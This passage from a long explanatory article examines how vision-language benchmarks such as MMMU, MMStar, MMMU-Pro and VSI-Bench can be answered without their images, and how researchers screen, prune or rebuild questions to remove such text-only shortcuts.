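| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
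| Object replaced with a different one | 27–63% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and a person who saw a glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand would probably also say there was a glove. Replacing the object is a stricter test, because the correct answer is then "no". The six models in this test still answered "yes" for between 27% and 63% of the 117 edited photographs. They may have relied on the surroundings, since a baseball field makes a glove likely even when none is visible.

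Question-only and image-only baselines cannot detect this shortcut, because it depends on both the object named in the question and the scene in the photograph. It resembles Feng and colleagues' code words in this respect. Hessel and Lee's projection would not expose it either, since the model does combine its two inputs.

The edits affected the models even when the answer stayed the same. Lan and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The average was 4.56 for the original photographs, equivalent to "yes" being about 96 times as likely as "no". It fell to 2.20, or about 9 times as likely, when the object's pixels were blacked out, and to 1.05, or about 3 times as likely, when the object was replaced.

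## MMMU and benchmarks filtered to require the image

A person can answer a POPE question by looking at the photograph, without special knowledge. MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) is much harder, yet a well-informed model can often answer its questions without the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes MMMU as about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. The questions come with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures, and most have four answer options. Developers commonly report MMMU scores when they release a model that accepts images.

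### Blind scores on MMMU

Brown and colleagues removed the images from the 847 multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still answered 52.3% of them correctly. Chance is about 25%, so its score corrected for guessing is 36%. It could probably have done better, because Brown and colleagues limited its answers to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and counted refusals as wrong. Yue and colleagues report that it scored 69.1% with images, but their evaluation also included 53 free-form questions, so the gap of 17 points is approximate.

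*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five newer but mostly small models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, the set of questions about science diagrams.

A vision-language model combines an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, with a language model, which reads the question and writes the answer. Brown and colleagues compared three versions of the open model LLaVA-OneVision with language models of different sizes. On MMMU, a larger language model raised the score more than the images did. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 42.8% without images and 49.4% with them, a gain of about 7 points. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the version with 72 billion parameters scored 8 points higher than the 7-billion one when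 both had the images.

Without images, all three versions receive the same text, so a larger one can score higher only by using that text better. Roberts and colleagues found with T5 that larger language models remember more facts, which helps with college-level questions. Larger models may also be better at reasoning or at spotting clues in the answer options. But on VSI-Bench, where the questions are about particular rooms, blind scores stayed flat as the language model grew, so larger models don't always guess better. Brown and colleagues also found that a blind model learned little from training on MMMU's own questions. Knowledge from pretraining is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the blind score.

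*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two separate models. Qwen3-8B, which accepts only text, scored 46.2% on MMMU without any information from the images, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.3% with the images. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 55.4% when the smaller model described each image for it without access to the question. The images therefore contain useful information, but on this test a language model's greater knowledge can make up for most of what is lost without them.

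### A question that gives away its answer

One MMMU question asks students to label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection, in which a virus infects a bacterium. The figure marks the stages with the letters A to E, and the options assign a name to each letter.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | attachment | penetration | biosynthesis | maturation | lysis |
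| 2 | penetration | attachment | biosynthesis | maturation | lysis |
| 3 | biosynthesis | penetration | attachment | maturation | lysis |
| 4 | attachment | maturation | biosynthesis | penetration | lysis |

Yue and colleagues gave this text to Llama 3 70B without the figure. The model generated a reply stating that it couldn't see the image but that the first option fit the standard sequence of stages. A virus has to attach to a cell before it can get inside, and the cell bursts (lysis) only after new viruses have formed. The answer also relied on the assumption that the letters in the figure followed the order of infection, as they normally would in a textbook.

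A student who knew no biology could find the answer too. Each wrong option swaps two stages of the correct sequence, so the most common name in each column is the correct one, and together these names give option 1.

Small changes would fix both problems. If the letters in the figure were out of order, a student would have to look at the drawing to match them to the stages. The wrong options could also be written so that they aren't all variations on the same sequence. Another MMMU question asks which group most strongly supported "The Grange, represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". Anyone who knows that the Grange was a farmers' organisation can choose "Western farmers". If the question left out the name, they would first have to work out from the cartoon whom the figure represents.

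### Screening questions with eight blind models

Rewriting thousands of questions by hand is slow, so researchers have mostly used blind models to find the ones to discard. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, used this method to build the MMStar benchmark. They started with 22,401 questions from MMMU and five other benchmarks, and had eight language models answer them without the images. They gave the six open models two solved examples first, which made them less likely to refuse or to answer in the wrong format. The examples raised Qwen1.5-72B's score on MMMU from 21.4% to 42.4%.

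A question stayed in the pool if no more than two of the eight models got it right, which left 11,607 candidates. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these by hand, 250 for each of six broad skills, such as fine-grained perception and mathematics. They checked that each answer depended on the image, and aimed to cover a range of skills, mostly advanced ones. To vary the difficulty, they considered how many of 16 vision-language models had answered each question correctly with the image.

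Without images, 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on MMStar, where chance is 24.6%. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that the questions require the image. However, eight of those models had screened the questions, which were chosen partly because these models got them wrong. Scores far below chance, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12.2%, must also come partly from refusals or unreadable answers. A test by Brown and colleagues is more convincing because it used a model that took no part in the screening. Without images, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar, compared with 34.2% on MMMU.

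GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 46.1% on MMStar with low-resolution images and 57.1% with high-resolution ones. This gain is further evidence that MMStar's questions require the image, because a sharper image would not help with questions that can be answered from the text.

### Leaked test items

A blind model can also be right because it has seen the question before. The text used to train a language model may include questions from a benchmark, and so may the images and questions used to turn it into a vision-language model. Chen, Li and colleagues think this leakage is usually unintentional, since developers can't know which data a future benchmark will use. They propose two measures:

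multi-modal gain = score with images − score without images

multi-modal leakage = max(0, score without images − score of the original language model)

The first measure is the gap between a vision-language model's scores with and without images. The second compares its score without images to the score of the language model it was built from. Learning to use images should not in itself help a model answer without them, so a higher score for the vision-language model suggests that its additional training data contained some of the test questions.

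The most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, a gain of 1.2 points. Its original language model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 25.7%, which gives a leakage of 17.9 points. But Mixtral was given no solved examples in this comparison. With two, it scored 35.1%, which reduces the leakage to 8.5 points. More than half of the apparent leakage could therefore come from Sphinx-X-MoE learning the expected answer format. Its additional training may also have taught it facts that help with MMMU without including any MMMU questions.

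The table gives averages for the 16 vision-language models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain from images | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ScienceQA | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| AI2D | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| MathVista | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| MMStar | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| SEED-Bench | 33.7 | 11.1 |
| MMBench | 50.1 | 8.9 |

MMBench's lead over SEED-Bench is partly due to scoring. Chen, Li and colleagues list MMBench's chance level as 0, compared with 24.3% for SEED-Bench, so MMBench's blind scores include fewer lucky guesses. MMStar has the lowest leakage, as its builders intended, although their screening would have removed most questions that the original language models could answer, whatever the reason.

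Images helped least on MMMU. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of overlap between its subjects and the models' training data. Two other explanations are that many questions don't need the image and that the models of early 2024 couldn't read technical figures. The gain from images also depends on the model. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, seeing the images raised InternLM-XComposer2's score by 28 points but raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's by only 3. On MMMU, none of the models they tested gained more than 10 points. GPT-4o later gained roughly 17, which suggests that the earlier models' poor vision was part of the problem.

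*Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison of benchmarks with and without images. The average gap was under 5 points on MMMU, MathVista, AI2D and ScienceQA. The blind models scored nearly 40 points above chance on GQA and on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. They scored below chance on MMVP and the perception part of MME, and Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that vision is especially important there. But a blind score below chance is no stronger evidence of this than a score at chance, since refusals or a preference for one answer can lower it. The paper also reports that the benchmarks that tested vision well had very few questions.

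### How MMMU-Pro excluded questions

Yue and colleagues, who had also worked on MMMU, repaired it in three steps. First, four open language models attempted each question ten times without the image. The models had to answer even if they responded that the image was needed. Yue and colleagues excluded a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 from each subject.

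This rule is more lenient than MMStar's. Suppose every model has the same probability of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The question then survives the screening with the following probability.

| Probability of a correct blind answer | Survives MMStar's rule | Survives MMMU-Pro's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | over 99% |
| 50% | 14% | 85% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 3% |

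MMStar's rule discards about a third of the questions on which models can only guess without the image, but it also removes most of those they answer correctly half the time. MMMU-Pro's rule keeps nearly all of the first group, but also most of the second. These figures are only a guide because real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its answers and different models share knowledge. MMStar could lose good questions and still have enough, because it needed only 1,500 from a pool of more than 22,000.

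The second step made guessing harder by increasing the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the additional options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730. Model-written options carry a risk, since those in MMLU-Pro made guessing easier for a trained model.

Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds, and took a photograph or screenshot of it. In this version, the model receives the question and options only as part of the image.

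| Answerer | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Filtered, ten options | Question inside image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |

The MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two columns. Every model scores lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, by between 16.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 26.9 points (VILA). Yue and colleagues estimate that human experts would score between 73% and 85% on MMMU-Pro, but they calculated this from people's answers to the original MMMU and did not test anyone on the new version.

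The MMMU-Pro paper takes the lower scores as evidence that the benchmark prevents shortcuts and guessing, but only part of the drop supports this. Filtering lowered GPT-4o's score by about 4 points, and the extra answer options lowered it by another 11. After correction for chance, its score fell from 53% with four options to 47% with ten, so lucky guesses account for nearly half of those 11 points. The rest may reflect the difficulty of choosing among a larger number of plausible answers, which would also make a text-only exam harder.

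Even when the question is inside the image, a model can read the text in the screenshot and answer from its knowledge without using the figure. Most of the models could read the text accurately. The ordinary blind test can't detect this shortcut, because removing the image also removes the question. To detect it, researchers would have to keep the text in the screenshot and cover only the figure.

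Blind scores are more direct evidence of what the repair achieved. In *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, Qwen3-8B scored 31% on a small sample of MMMU-Pro questions in the standard format, compared with 46.2% on MMMU. Corrected for chance, the scores are 21% on MMMU-Pro and 31% on MMMU. MMMU-Pro is therefore harder to answer from the text alone, but by 2026 a stronger model could still answer about half of it without images.

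### Filtering again with newer models

A filter removes only the questions its models can answer without the image, so it becomes less effective as models learn more. In MMGist, Yuan and colleagues repeated the screening with newer models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. They removed a question if their five models' average accuracy without the image was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%.

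They then removed questions that 12 models answered correctly more than 90% of the time with the image, since these no longer distinguish between models. Five models also judged whether questions were faulty, and human experts made the final decision. Of the 695 questions that all 12 models had failed, 27.8% had a defect such as a wrong or ambiguous answer. The finished benchmark has 7,262 questions.

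Filtering kept only 15.7% of MMMU, compared with 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. Some questions were removed because they were too easy with the image or had errors, so the removed MMMU questions can't all be assumed to be answerable without the image.

The filtering hardly changed the ranking of 27 vision-language models. Their order on MMGist had a correlation of 0.98 with their order on the unfiltered questions, where 1 would be an identical ranking. Questions that don't need the image may therefore do little harm when comparing models overall, perhaps because models with more knowledge also tend to have better vision. They matter more when the score is meant to measure visual ability.

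### Writing questions that need the image

Another option is to write new questions. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions about each. For the hardest set, Gemini received the image without the original question. Without the images, six open models scored between 1% and 9% on the new questions.

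Singla and colleagues conclude that the reworded questions can't be answered from text. But the same models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without images, even though these came from benchmarks such as AI2D and ScienceQA, where other researchers had found high blind scores. The low scores may therefore result more from how the test was run than from the new wording. A language model graded the answers, and if the tested models weren't given answer options, they couldn't use clues in the options or pick the right one by luck.

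The automatically written answers also contained many errors. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers in the hardest set and 12% to 22% in the other three. Models have more trouble guessing the answer when a question depends on small visual details, but the model that writes such a question is also more likely to answer it incorrectly.

### A benchmark with free-form answers

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026, uses human-written questions that require everyday inferences about an image or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. The rules exclude questions that require specialist knowledge. Such knowledge makes much of MMMU answerable without its images. The questions also have no answer options that could supply clues. The pictures and videos come from public websites and may be in the models' training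 data, but the questions are new.

Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of human review reduced them to 522. Most of the rejected tasks either had a plainly visible answer or allowed more than one reasonable answer. Because people made the selection, the low blind score reflects the tasks themselves, whereas the models that screened MMStar have low blind scores on it partly because of that screening.

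People scored 93.1%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested. GPT-6 Astra clearly used the videos when it had them, because its score on the video tasks rose by 17.9 points when the number of frames increased from 10 to 500.

Its blind score was 6.6%, and it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. The passes were concentrated on questions with two possible answers. One question was whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" on one attempt but changed its answer on the others. Another was which side of a player a puck went past. The model correctly guessed the left without the video, but got it wrong on all three attempts with the video.

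The researchers concluded that the model was guessing, which is consistent with how rarely it passed the same item more than once. Blind accuracy was much higher on videos (11.7%) than on images (2.4%), perhaps because questions about movement often have only two plausible answers.

The blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information, which probably lowered its score. The models that screened MMMU-Pro, by contrast, had to answer every time. If GPT-6 Astra had been required to answer, it would probably have passed more of the two-way questions by luck. Forced answers might also have revealed tasks whose wording gives a useful clue that the model was too cautious to act on.

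Free-form answers take more work to grade. Every task needs a reference answer and a list of criteria, 723 in total, and Claude Opus 5 judged whether each response met them all. The builders had two models from other companies regrade the responses of five models. Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the verdicts and ranked the models in the same order, but one judge was 2.4 points stricter on average. This difference is small compared with the 47-point gap, but it is over a third of the blind score. The judge also isn't given the image or video, so it may reject a correct answer that the reference answer doesn't cover.

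The format also doesn't prevent lucky guesses. About 72% of the tasks have only one criterion, so a one-word answer such as "behind" can be enough to pass. Requiring a model to name the visual evidence for its answer would make lucky passes rarer, but grading would depend more on the judge.

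## VSI-Bench and learning the answer patterns of a test set

The models that screened questions for MMStar and MMMU-Pro had not trained on those benchmarks, so they could miss questions that become easy once a model has learned a benchmark's answer patterns. Brown and colleagues measured how much a text-only model could learn from a test set itself, and found that it learned a great deal from VSI-Bench.

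### Questions made from templates

Yang and colleagues built VSI-Bench from 288 videos in which a camera moves through homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos came from three collections that already included a 3D model of each scene with its objects labelled, so a program could fill in question templates and calculate the answers. One such question is "How many chair(s) are in this room?" Seven of the eight question types came from templates, including questions about the distance between two objects, the longest dimension of an object and the order in which objects appear. People wrote the eighth type, about routes through a room.

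About half of the 5,130 questions have numerical answers, which earn partial credit. The scoring rule divides the model's error by the true value and compares the result with ten limits, from 5% to 50%. The score is the share of limits that the error is below. If a room has three chairs and the model answers "2", the error is 33%, which is below four of the limits, so the answer scores 0.4.

This rule rewards guessing. According to *ReVSI* (2026), which introduces a rebuilt version of the benchmark, "2" is the correct answer to 53% of the counting questions, and always answering "2" scores 62%. The template program helped create this pattern because Yang and colleagues left out objects that appear only once in a scene, which makes two the smallest possible count.

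Object sizes are predictable because objects of the same kind tend to be similar in size. Brown and colleagues calculated that beds in VSI-Bench average 216 cm in length, with a standard deviation of only 17 cm. For dishwashers, the figures are 90 cm and 3 cm, so a model that answers "90" for every dishwasher gets nearly full marks. Ceiling lights vary much more, averaging 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. A random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, scored 61.4% on the size questions without the videos, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object.

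CV-Bench, which also uses templates but asks about images, has similar patterns. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were closer in 60 of their 64 comparisons, and bookcases were closer in none of their 42.

Yang and colleagues tested six strong models on VSI-Bench without the video. The models' average scores were generally lower than the scores from always giving the most common answer, so they concluded that the video was essential. However, the blind models beat the most common answer on object size, and one model, LongVILA-8B, scored 47.5% on counting because it often answered "2".

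### Training a blind model on the test set

Brown and colleagues' method, the test-set stress test, has four steps.

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Score the model on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model until every fold has been scored.

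Each question therefore gets a score from a model that did not train on it. On VSI-Bench, each copy trains on about 4,100 questions and is tested on about 1,030 others. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one processor with Qwen2-7B, a small open model.

They train on the test set partly because most benchmarks of this kind have no training set. A separate training set could also miss patterns that arose by chance when the builders selected the test questions. The advice to "train on the test set" is deliberately provocative and is meant for people checking a benchmark before release, not for developers of the models that will be tested on it.

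The score of an individual question x is its bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the partial credit that the model's answer earns. The researchers also score the same model before training, which gives s₀(x), and subtract:

gain(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

Suppose training raises the probability a model gives to the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.80 on a question about which object appears first in a video. On a question about which object is closest to the stove, training raises the probability of the correct answer, "kettle", from 0.75 to 0.80. Both questions have a bias score of 0.80, but their gains are 0.55 and 0.05. The model learned to answer the first question from patterns in the test, but it could mostly answer the second before training.

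### How much the model learned

Averaging over all the questions gives the score for a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% | 13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0% | 46.0% | 21.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
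| VideoMME, questions about general videos | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded scores.)

Before training, the model scored about the same blind on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) and on MMStar (24.2%). After training, it scored 39.1% on VSI-Bench and 29.5% on MMStar. Someone who ran only the usual blind test, without training the model, would have missed this difference. A low score from an untrained model therefore does not show that a benchmark is hard to answer blind.

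Chance accounts for a little of this difference. Some of VSI-Bench's direction questions have only two or three options, so uniform guessing would score about 29% on its multiple-choice questions, compared with 24.6% on MMStar. Roughly three points of the gain on VSI-Bench only bring the model up to chance, but it still finishes about 10 points above chance on VSI-Bench and 5 points above on MMStar.

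MMMU shows the opposite combination. GPT-4o could answer about half of its multiple-choice questions without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on them. Qwen2-7B lost 0.7 points when scored by averaging probabilities, but it gained 5.4 when scored by how often its most likely option was correct. Each copy of the model also trained on only about 680 MMMU questions, a sixth as many as for VSI-Bench, and a larger set of similar questions might have revealed more.

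The gain on CV-Bench is less certain than the gain on VSI-Bench. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the CV-Bench gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points, while the VSI-Bench gain stayed near 18. Many of the untrained model's answers on CV-Bench also began with a word instead of an option letter. The researchers gave these answers the credit expected from random guessing, because counting them as wrong would have included learning the answer format in the measured gain. Learning the format may also explain part of the gain on VSI-Bench's numerical questions, if the untrained model sometimes failed to reply with a plain number.

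VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per video, so with random folds a model might also learn something about a room from questions in the training folds and use it on the remaining fold. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the model learned applied to rooms that were not in its training questions.

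### Whether the test is fair to the benchmark

The text-only model trains on the correct answers to four fifths of the test, which no model should see before being tested, so its score is a poor predictor of how well an ordinary model would do without the video. But a model can learn the same patterns without the test answers. Brown and colleagues applied VSI-Bench's templates to other rooms from the same three collections and trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 of the resulting questions.

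| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.7% | 25.9% |
| After this training | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Gain (points) | 20.4 | 18.8 |

The blind gain of 18.8 points is close to the 17.9 that Qwen2-7B gained from the test set itself. This largely answers the objection for VSI-Bench, because developers of spatial models often train on data made this way. *Lifting Unlabeled Internet-level Data for 3D Scene Understanding* (2026) reports a related effect, in which training on internet videos lowered counting scores. The paper attributes this mainly to the videos' object counts, which match VSI-Bench's peak at "2" much less closely than counts from two of the benchmark's source collections do.

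Some patterns may not be flaws. Beds are about two metres long, and knowing this is part of judging space well. Yang and colleagues point out that people estimate the size of unfamiliar objects by comparing them with familiar ones, such as a drinks can about 12 cm tall. The frequency of the answer "2" is harder to defend because it depends partly on a rule that excluded single objects. Subtracting the untrained model's score helps to separate the two cases, since a pretrained model can already roughly estimate the length of a bed. Brown and colleagues count anything that makes the video unnecessary as a shortcut, whatever its origin, but they let the benchmark's designers decide whether to rewrite a flagged question, vary the answers or accept the pattern.

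### Removing the most predictable questions

Designers can also delete the questions with the highest bias scores. Brown and colleagues propose iterative bias pruning, which removes a batch of these questions, retrains the blind model on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score is above a threshold.

The retraining matters because each removal changes the answer frequencies. Suppose 53 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2" and 22 have the answer "3". Removing 40 of the "2" questions makes "3" the most common answer, correct for 22 of the remaining 60. A second round can detect this new pattern.

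The loop comes from AFLite, an earlier algorithm that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues used to build *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common sense. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. The researchers trained a language model on 6,000 items, discarded those items, and used the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of 10,000 items, and had each classifier predict the answers to the items outside its sample.

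An item's score was the share of these predictions that were correct. In each round, the algorithm removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring items that scored at least 75%, and it stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. This left 12,282 items. One of the removed items was about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting". A classifier can match the positive word to the toy the monkey liked without working out what "them" refers to.

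Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later applied AFLite to SNLI, the dataset of paired sentences. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, but only to 88.3% when they cut the training set to the same size at random. Removing the same number of items in a single pass lowered it to 72.1%, so repeating the diagnosis lowered accuracy by a further 9.5 points.

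Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite removed some items that were simply easy. Its classifiers used both sentences, so they could not distinguish an easy item from one with a giveaway in its wording. Brown and colleagues' model does not receive the video, so a question that is easy only because the video makes the answer obvious should get a low bias score and stay in the test.

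### VSI-Bench with half its questions removed

Brown and colleagues created the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of this loop. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind, and they removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. To check that the choice of questions mattered, the researchers also removed the same share at random. The scores below are for the LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on the 10,000 template questions.

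| Questions | With video | Without video | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |
| 54% removed at random (average) | – | – | 12.4 |
| 54% removed by iterative pruning | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |

The blind score was bound to fall, since the filters targeted questions that are easy to guess. The wider gap is more informative because it shows that the filters mostly removed questions on which the video added little, which random removal did not do. The model was the same in every row, so the wider gap does not mean that it had become better at using the video.

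Iterative pruning widened the gap less than the hand-written filters did, despite removing the same share of questions. Its effect also depended on how the researchers applied it. A version that removed 1,000 questions without a quota for each question type left the gap at 12.4 points. On MMMU, where there was little to learn, pruning 100 questions changed the gap about as much as random removal could.

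VSI-Bench-Debiased makes the most difference for models that have learned the answer patterns. The gap widened considerably for only two of the seven models, this one and Cambrian-S, which was also trained for spatial questions. Cambrian-S's gap rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points. These two models also had the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the gap narrowed by half a point.

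The debiased set still contains many answer patterns. Training on the template questions raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score on this set by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 without it. The model therefore still got about two thirds of the benefit of training without the video, compared with over 90% on the original questions. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on this smaller set, so the filters may also have introduced new patterns.

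Pruning also changed the mix of questions. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2.3% of the easy ones, which raised the easy share of direction questions from 22% to 55%. Because easy direction questions have only two options, the chance level for direction questions rose from about 34% to 40% if every question counts equally. Brown and colleagues advise against treating the smaller set as a replacement for VSI-Bench. *ReTAC* (2026) averages its scores over the eight question types. This prevents the types with the most remaining questions from dominating, but it does not correct the mix of difficulty levels within a type.

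These changes make it hard to interpret a drop between the two versions. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its models scored only 6.3 points lower on the debiased questions, and takes this as evidence of real spatial understanding. LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points even before it was trained on the template questions, and 8.4 points afterwards. A 6.3-point drop is consistent with a modest reliance on patterns, but blind scores on both versions would be much better evidence. The mix of questions can also affect which model looks best. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* found that adjusting VSI-Bench scores for factors such as the kind of object and the size of the correct answer substantially changed the ranking.

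The choice of blind model also affects which questions are marked for removal. The 200 questions that the language model ranked highest for removal included only 68 of the random forest's top 1,000, where about 39 would be expected by chance. Part of the disagreement may arise because the language model ranked questions by gain and the random forest by bias score. Still, there is probably no single correct set of questions to delete.

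### Rebuilding the questions

ReVSI replaces the questions instead of deleting them. It relabels the objects in 381 scenes by hand and generates new questions with more varied answers. It brings back some objects that appear only once, adds questions about the total number of two kinds of object, and leaves beds and toilets out of the size questions. Always giving the most common answer now scores 52% on counting, down from 62%, and 17% on object size, down from 30%.

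Models trained on spatial questions lost much of their advantage on ReVSI. Cambrian-S scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench but 49.1% on ReVSI, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 61% on both. ReVSI also corrected many wrong answers in VSI-Bench, which explains some of the difference, since a model trained on similarly faulty labels may have learned the errors.

A more direct experiment tested whether models use the pattern when they have a video. The researchers removed every frame that showed the object in a counting question, so the correct answer became "0". People got all of these questions right, and GPT-5.2 got 74%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 55.8%, but two versions of it that other researchers had trained further on spatial questions got only 1.1% and 8.1%. This is strong evidence that the extra training had taught them to answer from habit. If their training questions, like VSI-Bench's, were only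 about objects that were present, they may also have learned that zero is never an answer.

VSI-Bench is still widely used despite these problems. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3% on it for a 10-billion-parameter model, close to the 79% that people scored on a sample of the questions. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% on VSI-Bench and 62.8% on ReVSI.

### Driving questions with wrong options written by a model

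Answer options written by a language model can contain much stronger patterns than those made from a template. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues found this while making training and test questions at Zoox, a self-driving car company (*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They started with about 60,000 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above, each labelled with what one vehicle or other road user did, such as changing lanes or making a U-turn. Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a sentence and wrote three wrong answers to go with it.

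The researchers inspected a sample of the questions and found no obvious giveaways, such as wrong answers that differed in length from the right ones. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, where chance was 25%, and two other models scored closer to chance. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the questions with their videos, and blanked out the videos at test time.

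Some questions included the option that the road user was not visible, which is a sensible answer to a blank video. On the questions without this option, the small model's blind score rose from 23.4% before training to 91.9% after, which is 66.9 points above chance. Specialists who watched the videos averaged a similar 88.7% on a sample of the full test.

Kulgod and colleagues kept the correct answers but replaced the wrong ones. For each question, they picked three other manoeuvres and borrowed sentences that Gemini had written as correct answers for other clips, changing only the name of the road user. Every option now came from the same source, and the manoeuvres were about equally common, so a sentence about a U-turn was correct about as often as one about a lane change. The wording therefore no longer gave away the answer. VQA v2 had similarly paired each question with two photographs.

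| Training and test questions | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | With video, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options written by Gemini | 23.4% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| Wrong options borrowed from other clips | 23.1% | 27.9% | 75.7% |

(The blind scores leave out questions with the "not visible" option. The scores with video cover the whole test.)

The blind score after training fell to 2.9 points above chance. The score with video also fell, to 75.7%, probably because the model now had to learn to interpret the clips. The score with video rose to 92.1% when the researchers also trained the parts of the model that process images and hid the answer options during part of early training. The blind score for that version was 29.9%, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the video.

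The blind score of 27.9% may still be lower than a model could reach by learning patterns in the text. This model had the videos during training, so its training encouraged reliance on the wording less than that of Brown and colleagues' text-only model did. One pattern also remained in the excluded questions. "Not visible" was the correct label for 18.8% of the clips, about three times as many as any single manoeuvre. If the researchers drew the wrong options evenly from the other labels, "not visible" would be correct nearly half the time it appeared, about twice the chance level.

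## Medical image questions answered without images

A language model also wrote the answer options for the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, and these options were as easy to learn as those in the driving questions. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported that a small text-only model had ranked first on this benchmark. They also measured how leading models of late 2025 respond when an image is missing, and proposed a way to remove questions that models can answer without the image from benchmarks.

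### A chest X-ray test passed without the X-rays

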